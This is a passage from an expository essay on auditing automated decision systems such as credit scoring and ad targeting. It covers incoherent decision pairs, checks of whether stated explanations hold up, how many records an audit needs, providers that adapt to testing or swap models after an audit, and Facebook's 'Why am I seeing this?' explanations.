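Human decisions are less consistent than those of most models, so testers usually have to compare many pairs. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers responded to 9.65% of the CVs with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. About 8% of employers favoured the white-sounding names, while about 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding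 ones. A difference at one employer could easily have been chance, so the evidence of discrimination came from the imbalance across more than 1,300 job advertisements.

Two people sent to test a nightclub also never match exactly. They may differ in manner or clothes, and a bouncer who sees the same person twice may remember her. A tester can send a model the same file as often as the provider allows and change only one entry, so a single pair of the model's decisions can be much stronger evidence.

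One applicant found such a pair on her own. After iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, rejected her, she applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise the same information, and the company offered her an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, in what Barach describes as the commission's first settlement over automated rejection. Two applications were enough because the alleged rule was a fixed age limit and she guessed which entry to change.

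## How much do the explanations add to what the decisions reveal?

An incoherent pair consists of two decisions, so an observer can find one without reading any explanations. If she has collected many decisions and found no such pair, the explanations may still expose a contradiction, either between two of the provider's reasons or between a reason and a decision. This can happen only if each reason covers enough people. A provider that gives very narrow reasons can therefore lie in every letter without contradicting itself.

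### How a provider can stay consistent

Suppose observers have submitted N inputs, x¹ to xᴺ, and found no incoherent pair among them. Let z stand for any combination of legitimate features, and define

$$C'(z)=\begin{cases}C(x^i) & \text{if } z=x_l^i \text{ for some } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This definition never assigns two different values to one combination, because that would require two inputs with the same legitimate features and different decisions. The function ignores every discriminatory feature and agrees with all N decisions, so a legitimate provider could have made the same decisions. The observers therefore can't tell from the decisions alone which kind of provider they face.

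The explanations may not help either. Suppose the bank that lends to citizens who earn at least £25,000 and to foreigners who earn at least £45,000 sends letters that mention only people with the applicant's exact income. A foreigner on £30,000 reads that the bank refuses people who earn £30,000, a citizen on £31,000 that it lends to people who earn £31,000, and a foreigner on £32,000 that it refuses people who earn £32,000. These letters don't contradict one another. Two letters conflict only when a citizen and a foreigner with the same income receive different decisions, and observers would notice that from the decisions alone.

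These three letters look odd. An observer who assumes that a higher income never hurts an applicant would suspect the bank at once, though again she would need only the decisions. With 24 features instead of one, such comparisons are rarely possible, because one applicant seldom does better than another on every feature.

A provider can give reasons this narrow without keeping records. If it does record its answers, it can risk wider reasons. Before sending a letter, it checks the proposed rule against all its past decisions and narrows the rule until none of them contradicts it. If a group of customers complains at once, the provider can even give them all the function C′. But if applications keep arriving, a wide rule may fail for a later applicant. The provider must then either change its decision on that applicant to fit an old letter or contradict that letter.

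Software that checks rules against past cases already exists for honest purposes. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) explains one prediction of high default risk by noting that the model made the same prediction for all 700 people in the data who had an external risk score below 63 and a revolving debt burden above 73. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later version of the work, calls such a rule globally consistent because every previous case that meets its conditions has the same prediction.

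An applicant learns much more from this rule than from a sentence about her own exact file, but the rule describes only past cases. If someone had chosen the rule before looking at the data, 700 cases without an exception would give 95% confidence that it fails for fewer than 0.43% of the people it covers. The software instead searches the data for rules without exceptions, so the failure rate among new applicants could be higher.

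### Why broad reasons are easier to refute

Suppose the bank gives the foreigner on £30,000 the broader reason from earlier, "we refuse everyone who earns less than £45,000". The bank accepts citizens who earn between £25,000 and £45,000, so each of them is a counterexample. If half the applicants are citizens, and 40% of each group earn between those two amounts, then 20% of all applicants are counterexamples. She needs the incomes and decisions of 21 random applicants to have a 99% chance of finding one, though the sample might not include anyone with exactly her income.

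Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, separate two properties that an observer could check in this way. Let e(x) be the explanation given for x, and let x′ be another person picked at random. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{consistency}&=\Pr\big(C(x')=C(x)\;\big|\;e(x')=e(x)\big)\\ \text{sufficiency}&=\Pr\big(C(x')=C(x)\;\big|\;e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\big).\end{aligned}$$

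An explanation is consistent if everyone who receives it gets the same decision, and sufficient if everyone it fits gets that decision, including people who receive a different explanation. In one example, a program labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. The explanation is consistent if every picture the program explains by a zebra gets that label. It is sufficient if every picture containing a zebra gets the label, even when the program explains some of them by a baobab tree.

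The difference between consistency and sufficiency matters when a bouncer lies about why he refuses people. Suppose 20 people in the queue are wearing white shoes. He turns away five of them because of their skin colour, tells them "no white shoes", and lets the other 15 in. The excuse is perfectly consistent, since everyone who heard it was turned away, but its sufficiency is only 25%, because he refused five of the 20 people in white shoes. A bouncer who never gives the excuse to people he admits will always pass a test of consistency, so an observer has to check the shoes of the people who got in.

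Some explanations don't allow this second test. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is always perfectly consistent. Its values add up to the difference between the person's score and a fixed average, so two people with identical values must have the same score. But a list of SHAP values does not specify which other people it applies to, so the researchers do not assess its sufficiency. A closest counterfactual is more useful for this test. If the nearest file with a different decision is a certain distance away, every file closer than that must get the applicant's decision, and an observer can look for exceptions.

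### What narrowness costs the observer

Suppose a letter contains a rule that covers 5% of applicants and is wrong for 10% of them. On average, one random record in 200 then contradicts the rule, so the observer needs about 919 records for a 99% chance of finding a contradiction. If the rule covers only 0.01% of applicants and is still wrong for 10% of those it covers, she needs about 460,000.

She is much more likely to find a contradiction with many letters. If 1,000 applicants pool theirs, they can test each person's rule on the other 999, for 999,000 tests in total. Even if each rule covers only 0.01% of applicants and is wrong for 10% of those it covers, they should expect to find about ten contradictions. But the provider can reply that its reasons are approximations and that a few exceptions are normal. To answer this, the group has to measure how often the rules fail, which takes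 far more data.

Consistency and sufficiency are hard to measure when explanations rarely repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues tested their method on decision trees that explained their own predictions, so the true values of both were 100%. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, and therefore up to 2,048 different explanations, the estimate reached 90% only after 4,300 records. The number of records that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of different explanations.

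In the extreme case, everybody gets a unique explanation, such as "because it is specifically you." The researchers explained a program's classification of film reviews by highlighting every word in the review. These explanations are trivially accurate, since two identical reviews would get the same label. But no two reviews in the sample were identical, so the estimates of both consistency and sufficiency were zero. The researchers also prove that when all explanations are unique, a perfect explainer and one with a consistency and sufficiency of only 50% can produce identical explanations on every finite sample, so an observer could never tell them apart.

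An honest provider may also have good reasons for giving narrow explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues used anchors to explain the prediction for a 38-year-old farm or fishery worker in the census income data. When they set the required precision at 50%, the program returned a rule that covered 7,438 people in the test data and was correct for about 95% of them. When they raised it to 95%, the rule covered only 1,690 people and was correct for about 98%. A regulator who demands more accurate explanations may therefore get narrower ones, which are harder to check.

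### How many records an audit needs

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses how much data such an audit needs, depending on how broad the explanations are. It treats an explanation as a region R around the applicant and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the real model inside R. For an anchor, R is a box, such as "income below £45,000", and g gives everyone in the box the same decision. For LIME and gradient-based methods, R is roughly a small ball around the applicant and g is a linear formula.

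The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr\big(g_x(x')\neq C(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\big).$$

At our bank, 60% of applicants earn less than £45,000, and a third of those are citizens who get the loan. The rule "refuse everyone who earns less than £45,000" therefore has a local loss of one third.

An auditor sets a limit, γ, on local loss. The explainability loss is the share of the population whose explanations have a local loss of γ or more. The researchers preferred this to an average because an average would not distinguish a provider that gives a few people terrible explanations from one that gives many people mediocre ones. The locality, λ, is the smallest share of the population that any of the provider's explanations covers.

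The auditor receives the files of random people, with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate the explainability loss. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of records she needs can grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the population that any explanation covers. If every explanation covers at least 1% of the population, she needs some multiple of 100 records. If some cover only one person in a million, she may need some multiple of a million.

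The proof compares a situation where about half the population has bad explanations with one where the share is slightly higher. The researchers arrange the decisions so that an auditor gets no information about which situation she is in until she has seen a certain number of people from the same region. When regions are tiny, a random sample rarely includes that many from one region. Combining results from thousands of regions doesn't help, because in this construction a region with fewer people than that in the sample provides no evidence at all.

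They also give a method that works when regions are large. The auditor splits the records in half and tests the explanations from one half on the people in the other. To estimate the share of bad explanations to within ε₂, while allowing a relative error of ε₁ in the threshold γ, she needs at most about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

records, ignoring logarithmic factors. This also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so the two results agree about the effect of narrow explanations, at least when the auditor wants a precise estimate.

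### How narrow real explanations are

To show how small λ can become, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine a population spread over three spheres, one inside another, in a space with d features. The model gives one decision to everyone on the middle sphere and the other decision to everyone on the inner and outer spheres. Consider a person on the outer sphere whose explanation is a linear rule inside a ball. If the ball is large, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them, and the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people inside. To do better, the ball must shrink until it covers at most

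$$3^{1-d}$$

of the population. With three features this is one person in nine. With 24, the number in the German Credit experiment, it is about one in 94 billion, or 10⁻¹¹. Even if everybody on Earth had applied for a loan, the region would probably contain no one but the applicant.

The three-spheres example illustrates what can happen with many features, but it is not an estimate for banks, because loan applicants do not lie on three spheres. The anchors in the census data covered thousands of people, and the credit-risk rule covered 700. The researchers accept that anchors can be useful and auditable on tables with few features. They expect the worst problems with images, where an explanation may apply to little beyond the one image it explains.

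The lower bound is also weaker than "1/λ" suggests. The proof gives 1/(2592 λ^(1−8ε)), where ε is the larger of the two error tolerances. For λ = 10⁻¹¹ and a tolerance of 1%, this is about five million records, which is more than most groups of customers could collect but far below 94 billion. The theorem also shows only that some provider with a given locality is this hard to audit. If nearly all of a provider's explanations are broad and a handful are tiny, λ is still small, but an auditor could ignore the tiny ones and lose little accuracy.

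An auditor of anchors needs to know the average decision in the region around each person. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of how much data it takes to estimate this. Broadly, the amount depends on how many people one can pick who all lie outside one another's regions. If every region covers the whole population, that number is one and the auditor needs little data. If there are thousands of small, separate regions, the auditor needs far more.

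The task can take a lot of work even if the auditor already knows the model. She still has to find out how many people of each kind are in each region, because that determines how often the explanation is right. If she had a copy of the bank's model and no data about the bank's applicants, she could find exceptions to a rule but couldn't measure how common they were.

### What the audit leaves out

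With Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's own method, a large enough group of users can audit broad explanations, so their conclusion that groups of users "are never in the position to audit explanations" is too strong. Their result also applies only to observers who receive random records. An auditor who can choose her queries can read an explanation's region from the letter and submit files that fall inside it, even if the region is so small that applicants rarely come from it.

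The analysis doesn't cover SHAP values, because its definitions require a region or a rule and SHAP values come with neither. The lower bound also requires at least one feature that varies continuously, such as weight. If every feature is yes-or-no, many people may have identical files, and no region can be smaller than such a group.

A provider that passes the audit may still be misleading people, and the researchers describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for trust. For example, a rule whose region contains only the applicant is always right about everyone it covers, and a cherry-picked counterfactual can also be true.

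### When an explanation adds nothing at all

A broad explanation can also be uninformative if it allows exceptions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models an observer considers possible. The decision rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other people, it rules out some pattern of decisions that the applicant's own decision left possible.

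If the observer knows only that the model is a decision tree, which could be of any size, then neither SHAP values nor an anchor with a precision below 100% rules out any pattern of decisions the observer might see. For example, a bank might say, "we refuse 90% of people who earn less than £45,000". Even if the observer looks at ten such people and the bank approved them all, a large enough tree could still refuse 90% of the group by treating everyone else differently. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of these explanations still rules out no pattern, provided that the anchors do not overlap. This is true even if the provider is honest and computes every explanation perfectly.

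An anchor with no errors, however, is informative because it fixes the decision for everyone in its region. A counterfactual is informative if it is the closest one, but practical programs search by trial and error and don't guarantee that they find it. All the methods are informative if the observer knows that the model is simple enough, such as a tree of limited depth.

The definition is very strict because it counts only what an observer can exclude with certainty. If the bank really refused 90% of a group, the chance that ten random members would all be approved is one in ten billion. Any sensible observer would reject the bank's statement, although the tree that makes it true does exist. Günther and colleagues show that customers who want certainty need either rules without exceptions or outside knowledge about the model. They leave a version based on probabilities to future research,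 so customers may still be able to learn something from comparing thousands of explanations.

### What honest explanations would be worth

Explanations can be very valuable when the auditor knows they are true. For a linear classifier, a single closest counterfactual is enough to establish whether the model uses a feature. Yadav and colleagues also studied decision trees, where the provider answers each query with the decision and the path that led to it.

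The auditor wants to know whether the decision tree uses sex as a feature. She submits a random file and reads the path. If the path tests sex, she stops. If not, she picks one of the tests on the path, changes her file so that it takes the other branch, and submits the changed file. Whenever the new file would follow a path she has already seen, she replaces it with a random one. In the worst case she explores the whole tree, so the number of queries grows with the tree's size, but in practice she usually finishes much sooner. The table compares this method with submitting random pairs of files that differ only in the chosen feature.

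| Data and feature | Tree depth | Nodes in tree | Nodes that test the feature | Average queries with honest paths | Average queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, gender | 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult Income, gender | 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit Default, sex | 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit Default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

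With honest paths, the auditor needed between about a twentieth and a fifth as many queries as with random pairs. However, random pairs reveal only cases where the decision changes, whereas a path can also name sex when the tree tests it and then reaches the same decision on both branches. In that case, there may be no incoherent pair.

Anchors helped less. An auditor who receives a true anchor knows what decision the other files in the box would get without submitting them. The useless anchors mentioned earlier contain only positive multiples of the applicant's own file, and a linear classifier with a threshold of zero always gives those the same decision. With more typical anchors, Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries to learn a linear model of the income data to the same accuracy.

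These reductions in queries all depend on the provider's honesty. A provider that prunes its tree before writing each letter would delete every test of sex from the paths. The auditor of the deeper Adult Income tree, who would have needed about ten queries with honest explanations, could then query indefinitely without seeing the word "sex" and might wrongly clear the provider.

### Should an examiner test the reasons or the decisions?

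An auditor who doubts the explanations could check them first. For anchors, Yadav and colleagues suggest submitting random files from inside the box and counting how many get the stated decision. By their formula, measuring this share to within five percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 queries. If 5% of random pairs were incoherent, the auditor would need only 90 pairs, or 180 queries, to find an incoherent one with the same confidence. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the explanations and testing pairs when a provider is likely to lie.

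Explanations do badly in this comparison partly because an anchor may have exceptions, so the auditor has to measure how many there are. If the bank claims that a rule has no exceptions, she needs to find only one to disprove the claim. If the rule is wrong about 5% of the files in the box, 90 queries give her a 99% chance of finding one.

Bordt and colleagues reach the same recommendation because anyone who can check explanations can also test the decisions directly. They add that the provider has no incentive to choose explanations that expose its own discrimination, and that researchers still don't know how much an examiner can establish through queries alone.

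The argument is strongest for an examiner who can submit whatever files she likes. Bordt and colleagues also mention customers who pool their decisions and explanations, as a slightly more limited version of the same situation, but the limitation is serious. These customers can't submit a second file that differs only in citizenship, and they may wait a long time for two people who otherwise match. A broad rule lets them use people who don't match, as the foreigner could with 21 random records.

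Even an examiner with full query access may save time by reading the letters. In the German Credit experiment, an observer needed 107 random swaps to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent pair, because most swaps didn't affect the decision. But if a letter gives £45,000 as the threshold for everyone, the examiner can submit the profile of a citizen earning £44,000. If the bank approves him, she has refuted the letter with one query. That also proves a lie, which an incoherent pair alone can't do.

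## Can auditors catch a provider that adapts to being tested?

The query counts so far are based on the assumption that a provider answers a tester as it answers everyone else. The equivalent assumption in emissions testing proved false in 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some Volkswagen diesel models contained a software switch that cut their emissions under test conditions. On the road, the cars ran on a separate "road calibration" that made the emission controls less effective, according to *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020). Even accurate laboratory measurements therefore could not show what the cars emitted in daily use.

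*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the case as a warning about fairness audits, in which a company may choose the data the auditor sees. A remote model's provider is even better placed than a carmaker to adapt to a test, because every query passes through its own computers.

### How a provider can adapt

Auditors often have to announce themselves. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) argue in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* that an outside audit requires a right to audit, granted by law or by the platform. According to Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, current practice also requires auditors to notify platforms in advance. An auditor who gives no notice may still reveal herself by submitting the same file fifty times with one entry changed.

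A bank could evade such a test by giving both files the same decision whenever it recognised one. In the German Credit experiment, 4.25% of pairs were incoherent, so an observer needed 107 pairs to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one. If the bank recognised nine pairs in ten, the rate would fall to 0.425% and the observer would need 1,082 pairs. If it recognised every pair, the observer would find no incoherent ones, however many she tested.

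The bank can also limit queries. If it allows two applications a week, submitting 107 pairs takes about two years. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that ordinary rate limits could get a persistent tester blocked. Such limits also protect online models from attack, so a provider that imposes them isn't necessarily hiding anything.

Finally, the bank can pass the audit with a fair model and replace it afterwards.

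Researchers have already found unexplained differences between what a platform showed them and what it did elsewhere. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two cases involving Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in data that the company had supplied through the Social Science One research programme. Critics later found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of polarisation. Neither case proves that Meta intended to deceive researchers, but both left them with unreliable data.

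### Pooling what real customers receive

A bank can easily give an auditor special treatment, but decisions collected from its real customers are much harder to manipulate because the bank would have to change the loans it makes.

Covering every possible input is difficult because customers don't arrange to have different files. Doing so by chance for an input space X takes on the order of |X| log |X| observations, or about 14.5 million in the earlier example with a million combinations. A million volunteers could cover the same space by each taking a different combination, but their applications would be invented, and the bank might recognise them.

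Testers who know what to look for can manage with far less. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study of Uber's surge pricing, *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), in which Chen, Mislove and Wilson used 43 accounts that acted as customers. A surge price depends mainly on where and when somebody opens the app, so a few dozen well-placed accounts can reveal a lot. They would probably reveal less about a loan decision, which depends on the applicant's whole file.

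Pooling loan decisions also reduces customers' privacy. Anonymising the records lowers the risk but can weaken the evidence. If the group rounds everyone's savings to the nearest £10,000, two customers may appear to match when they don't, and the bank can claim that it treated them differently because of a difference hidden by the rounding.

### Checking one source against another

An auditor can combine official access with evidence from ordinary users, which Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues call a two-source audit in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. They prove that one source isn't enough, because a platform that knows the queries and the fairness measure can choose answers that pass the test. The auditor then learns that those answers are fair, but learns nothing about the model applied to customers.

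Their method has four steps:

1. The auditor queries the API that the platform has set up for audits and compares the approval rates of two groups. The platform passes if the lower rate is at least 80% of the higher one.
2. She collects decisions from a source the platform does not manipulate, such as its public website.
3. She matches the two sets of records and counts the disagreements.
4. She reports unfairness if the platform fails the first test, and manipulation if there are too many disagreements.

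If both sources should contain identical records, such as public posts on a social network, one disagreement is enough to flag the provider. Usually, though, the records differ in form. For example, a recruitment company's audit API might have a field for gender while its public website accepts only CVs. The auditor then has to guess each person's gender from their first name, and some disagreements will result from her own wrong guesses.

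The researchers simulated this with the Adult census income data. Their model gave women the favourable prediction 24% as often as men. On the audit API, the simulated platform changed 32% of the unfavourable predictions for women to favourable ones, just enough to pass the 80% test. The auditor guessed gender from the last letter of each name and was right 94.2% of the time.

With 127 cross-checks, the auditor's own mistakes would produce about seven disagreements on average, and would produce more than twelve only about 3% of the time. She can accuse the platform if she finds thirteen or more. The researchers report that an audit with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries caught the platform 70% of the time. Their results for other kinds of manipulation varied widely.

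| How the platform changed its answers about women | Amount of manipulation needed to pass | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a share of those it had refused | 32% | 70% |
| Raised their scores | 54% | 57% |
| Approved the refused women with the highest scores | 30% | 37% |
| Approved each refused woman with a fixed probability | 36% | 80% |

The researchers describe the first and last methods almost identically, so the gap between 70% and 80% probably comes from the slightly larger number of changes. The third result matters most because the provider chooses the method. A provider that approved the highest-scoring of the refused women would escape detection 63% of the time.

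More cross-checks help catch manipulation, but they leave the auditor fewer queries for measuring fairness. With about 340 cross-checks out of 750 queries, she always caught the basic manipulation, but her estimate of the ratio between the approval rates had a margin of error of about 57 percentage points. That is too wide to tell whether the ratio exceeds 80%. She would need more queries to do both well.

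Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also offer regulators a formula for choosing the number of cross-checks, but it predicts easier detection than their own results show. With 127 cross-checks and 32% manipulation, it predicts about 43 disagreements, which would make detection almost certain. One reason for the gap is that the formula counts 32% of all checked answers as false, whereas the simulated platform changed only the answers for refused women. A regulator who relied on the formula would probably order too few checks.

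The name test was also unusually easy. The researchers gave everyone in the data one of twenty names popular in France in 2024. Their rule treats names ending in "e" as female, so it would misclassify a man named Pierre. Less accurate guesses produce more disagreements even without manipulation, which makes manipulation harder to notice.

The auditor must measure the accuracy of her guesses without the platform's help. If the platform convinced her that her guesses were right only 66% of the time, she would expect 43 disagreements from an honest platform, so finding that many would not make her suspicious.

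The auditor's second source must also remain free of manipulation by the provider. On a public website, she can hide her identity by changing her IP address and imitating an ordinary visitor. This works well for social media, where she only has to look at what the platform shows her, but on a bank's website she would have to submit false applications or persuade real customers to share the bank's decisions on their applications.

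### Knowing what honest answers look like

An auditor without a second source may still know enough about the task to notice implausible answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the auditor a private set of files with known outcomes, which she uses to count the platform's wrong answers.

Suppose an auditor has the files of 500 citizens and 500 foreigners and knows that 300 of the citizens and 200 of the foreigners repaid their loans. The bank's real model also approves 300 citizens and 200 foreigners, but it is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 people. To show her equal approval rates, the bank must change at least 100 answers, for example by refusing 50 more citizens and approving 50 more foreigners. If 90 of those answers were correct and 10 were wrong, the errors rise from 100 to 180. If she expects at most 120 errors from a competent bank,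 she will become suspicious.

A more careful bank would change only borderline cases. If its model was right about half of them, changing all 100 would create 50 errors and correct another 50. The total number of errors would stay at 100, so the auditor would notice nothing.

The researchers tested this with photographs of celebrities and employment data from Minnesota. They manipulated the audit by applying standard methods for making unfair models fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. Platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries reduced the amount a platform could hide to zero in only one of the four cases they present, recognising whether a celebrity was smiling. That task is easy, so competent models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. Predicting who will repay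 a loan is harder, so the auditor would have to tolerate more errors.

The auditor must also keep her data secret. The researchers prove that a platform that knows which answers she will find plausible can always give answers that are both plausible and fair, so a public dataset doesn't protect her. Even a private one doesn't help if the true outcomes are equal across the two groups, because fair answers would then look plausible anyway.

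The theory rules out false accusations by assuming that an honest platform's answers always look plausible, which may not be true of real banks. A bank that sincerely chose equal approval rates, even though this made its decisions less accurate, could also make 180 errors and look like a manipulator. The auditor would also struggle to obtain loan outcomes, since nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

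### Changing the model after the audit

A provider doesn't have to lie during an audit if it can change its model later. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study how much a provider can change its model without being caught. They assume that the provider tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as a decision tree, and answers all her queries with a real model of that type. It may then switch to another model of the same type if the new one gives the same answers on every file she submitted. Otherwise she could expose the switch by resubmitting a file.

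If the declared type is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, an audited file reveals nothing about the others. The gap between two groups' approval rates can then end up anywhere within a range of width

$$2-(a_0+a_1),$$

where a₀ and a₁ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has checked. Only the number of people checked in each group matters, so no strategy for choosing them beats random sampling.

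For example, a bank approves 300 of 500 citizens and 200 of 500 foreigners. An auditor checks a random tenth of each group, and the bank then changes its model but keeps its decisions on the people she checked. If her sample has the same approval rates as the whole population, the new gap in approval rates could be anything from 92 percentage points in favour of citizens to 88 points in favour of foreigners. That range is 180 points wide, or 1.8, which matches the formula.

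Few banks would want either extreme, and many real models are too rigid to produce them. Godinot and colleagues measured flexibility by how well each type of model could fit random labels. They tested linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees (which combine many small trees), auditing 10% of each dataset. More flexible models left more room for manipulation. But on the income data and the Florida criminal records, the versions that best predicted new data left almost no room for it.

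An honest provider that only wants accurate predictions may therefore be easy to audit. A dishonest provider can choose a more flexible version of the same model, which reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most of the experiments. That is only the loss from making a later switch possible. A provider that used all of that flexibility to favour one group would probably lose far more accuracy.

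Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a company can widen an existing gap even when the auditor chooses the best people to check. They assume a single audit and a company that can use any model consistent with it. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B the number of people the auditor can check, and s_max the size of the larger group. The company can then widen the gap by at least

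$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\,0\right\}.$$

At the same bank, N is 400, counting the 200 refused citizens and the 200 approved foreigners. If the auditor uses all 100 of her checks on these people, the bank can still reverse the other 300 decisions and widen the gap by 300/500, from 20 points to 80. To prevent any widening, she would have to check all 400.

This is better than the 92 points the bank could reach after a random audit, but only in one direction. If she split her checks equally between the two groups, the bank could still reverse the gap completely by refusing every citizen and approving every foreigner. Her sample would also misrepresent the bank's current approval rates. Verma and colleagues show that requiring the sample to estimate the gap accurately gives the company more room to widen it later.

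In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the achievable changes were well below these limits. With logistic regression on the Florida criminal records, the model could change very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. The theory describes what a company could do with an unrestricted model, so it is a poor guide to what a bank with an ordinary scorecard can do.

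Godinot and colleagues nevertheless conclude that regulators need more than query access, because the provider chooses the model. They suggest either deeper access or certificates that the provider must produce and the auditor can check with little effort.

### Do these methods work on explanations?

The two-source audit, the test with private data and the limits on later changes all concern answers to fairness audits, and none of them tests whether a reason is true.

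A two-source audit could expose a bank that gave auditors one explanation and customers another. But in a public relations attack, the bank can give both the same false explanation, so the two sources would agree. The bank needs to recognise an auditor only if she starts looking for incoherent pairs.

Private data help even less with checking explanations. An auditor can find out who repaid a loan, but no dataset records the true reason for each of a bank's refusals. She can still recognise a stated reason that contradicts the bank's other decisions.

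Explanations might be more useful for limiting what a provider can change after an audit. Godinot and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations could make audits more robust, although they did not test this. An audited decision commits the bank to an outcome for only one applicant, whereas the statement "we refuse everyone who earns less than £45,000" would commit it to refusing the 60% of applicants in our earlier example who earn less than that. If the bank later approved one of them under the same declared policy, that applicant's letter alone would show that it had broken this commitment.

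## What have tests of real services' explanations found?

Someone who tests a service from outside usually can't check the stated reason for a decision, because only the provider knows the true one. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, which studied ads on Facebook. Advertisers there choose who should see each ad, and the "Why am I seeing this?" button should tell users what the advertiser chose. The researchers bought ads themselves, so they knew what the correct explanation was.

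### Buying ads to check the reasons

They first persuaded 35 colleagues and relatives to install a browser extension, which recorded 26,173 ads they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanations. They then ran 135 campaigns with harmless ads for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and usually bid about three times Facebook's suggested price so that the ads would appear. Campaigns aimed at fewer than 20 people often failed, so the researchers padded some target lists with public voter records and French phone numbers. Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer and produced 254 explanations, seen by 14 people.

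The fourteen people were not a representative sample of Facebook's users, but the researchers point out that one counterexample is enough to show that explanations are not always complete or correct.

Most explanations had two parts. The first stated one definite reason, such as the user's interest in electronic music. The second began "There may be other reasons" and listed an age range, a gender and a location. Andreou and colleagues call an explanation incorrect if the first part names something the advertiser never asked for, and misleading if only the second part does. The table shows their results. Some campaigns count in more than one row because they tested several things at once.

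| What the researchers asked for | Campaigns | What Facebook told the volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Three attributes at once | 28 | One of the three |
| Two attributes at once | 51 | One of the two |
| Two attributes of the same type | 23 | The more common one, in all 52 explanations |
| Attributes of different types | 61 | The type that comes first in this order: demographic, interest, customer list, behaviour |
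| Everyone except people with some attribute | 3 | Nothing about the exclusion |
| An attribute bought from the data broker Acxiom | 3 | Acxiom's name, but not the attribute |
| No particular location | 65 | That the advertiser might want people near the user's own location |

The third row matters most to users who want to know why they saw an ad. When an advertiser targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), Facebook mentioned only video games. The more common attribute is usually less revealing. Andreou and colleagues warn that a malicious advertiser could hide a sensitive attribute by adding another of the same type that applies to almost everybody, such as using Facebook on a mobile device. Facebook would then unknowingly give users a misleading explanation.

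Exclusions are even easier to hide. An advertiser could exclude a group of people from a job ad, and the button would not reveal this to anyone who saw the ad. The excluded people could not use the button because they would never see the ad.

Facebook's reasons were much weaker than the complete ones in Le Merrer and Trédan's model. An interest in video games did not guarantee that a user would see the ad, because the advertiser also required an interest in photography. Facebook could therefore omit an attribute without a surrogate.

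The researchers found a false suggestion only in the last row. They think that Facebook's software filled in the user's current location whenever the advertiser had not chosen one, and they do not believe that Facebook meant to mislead anyone. The evidence supports them, because the suggestion followed the same pattern in every campaign without a location and Facebook had little to gain from it. The experiments can't establish why Facebook left out other attributes. It may have wanted to keep the explanations short, but a rule that picks the most common attribute would also suit a company that preferred not to alarm its users.

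The volunteers' data also showed that two of Facebook's own disclosures contradicted each other. Facebook's Ad Preferences page shows users the attributes Facebook has inferred about them, but for 24 of the volunteers, the researchers found a total of 205 attributes that appeared in explanations of ads and never on that page. They did not have to buy any ads for this test, only to keep daily copies of the page. The figure of 893 features that Le Merrer and Trédan quote also comes from this page. It was the length of the longest list for any one volunteer, while the median was 153, and neither number measures how many inputs Facebook's models used.

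### What Meta has changed since

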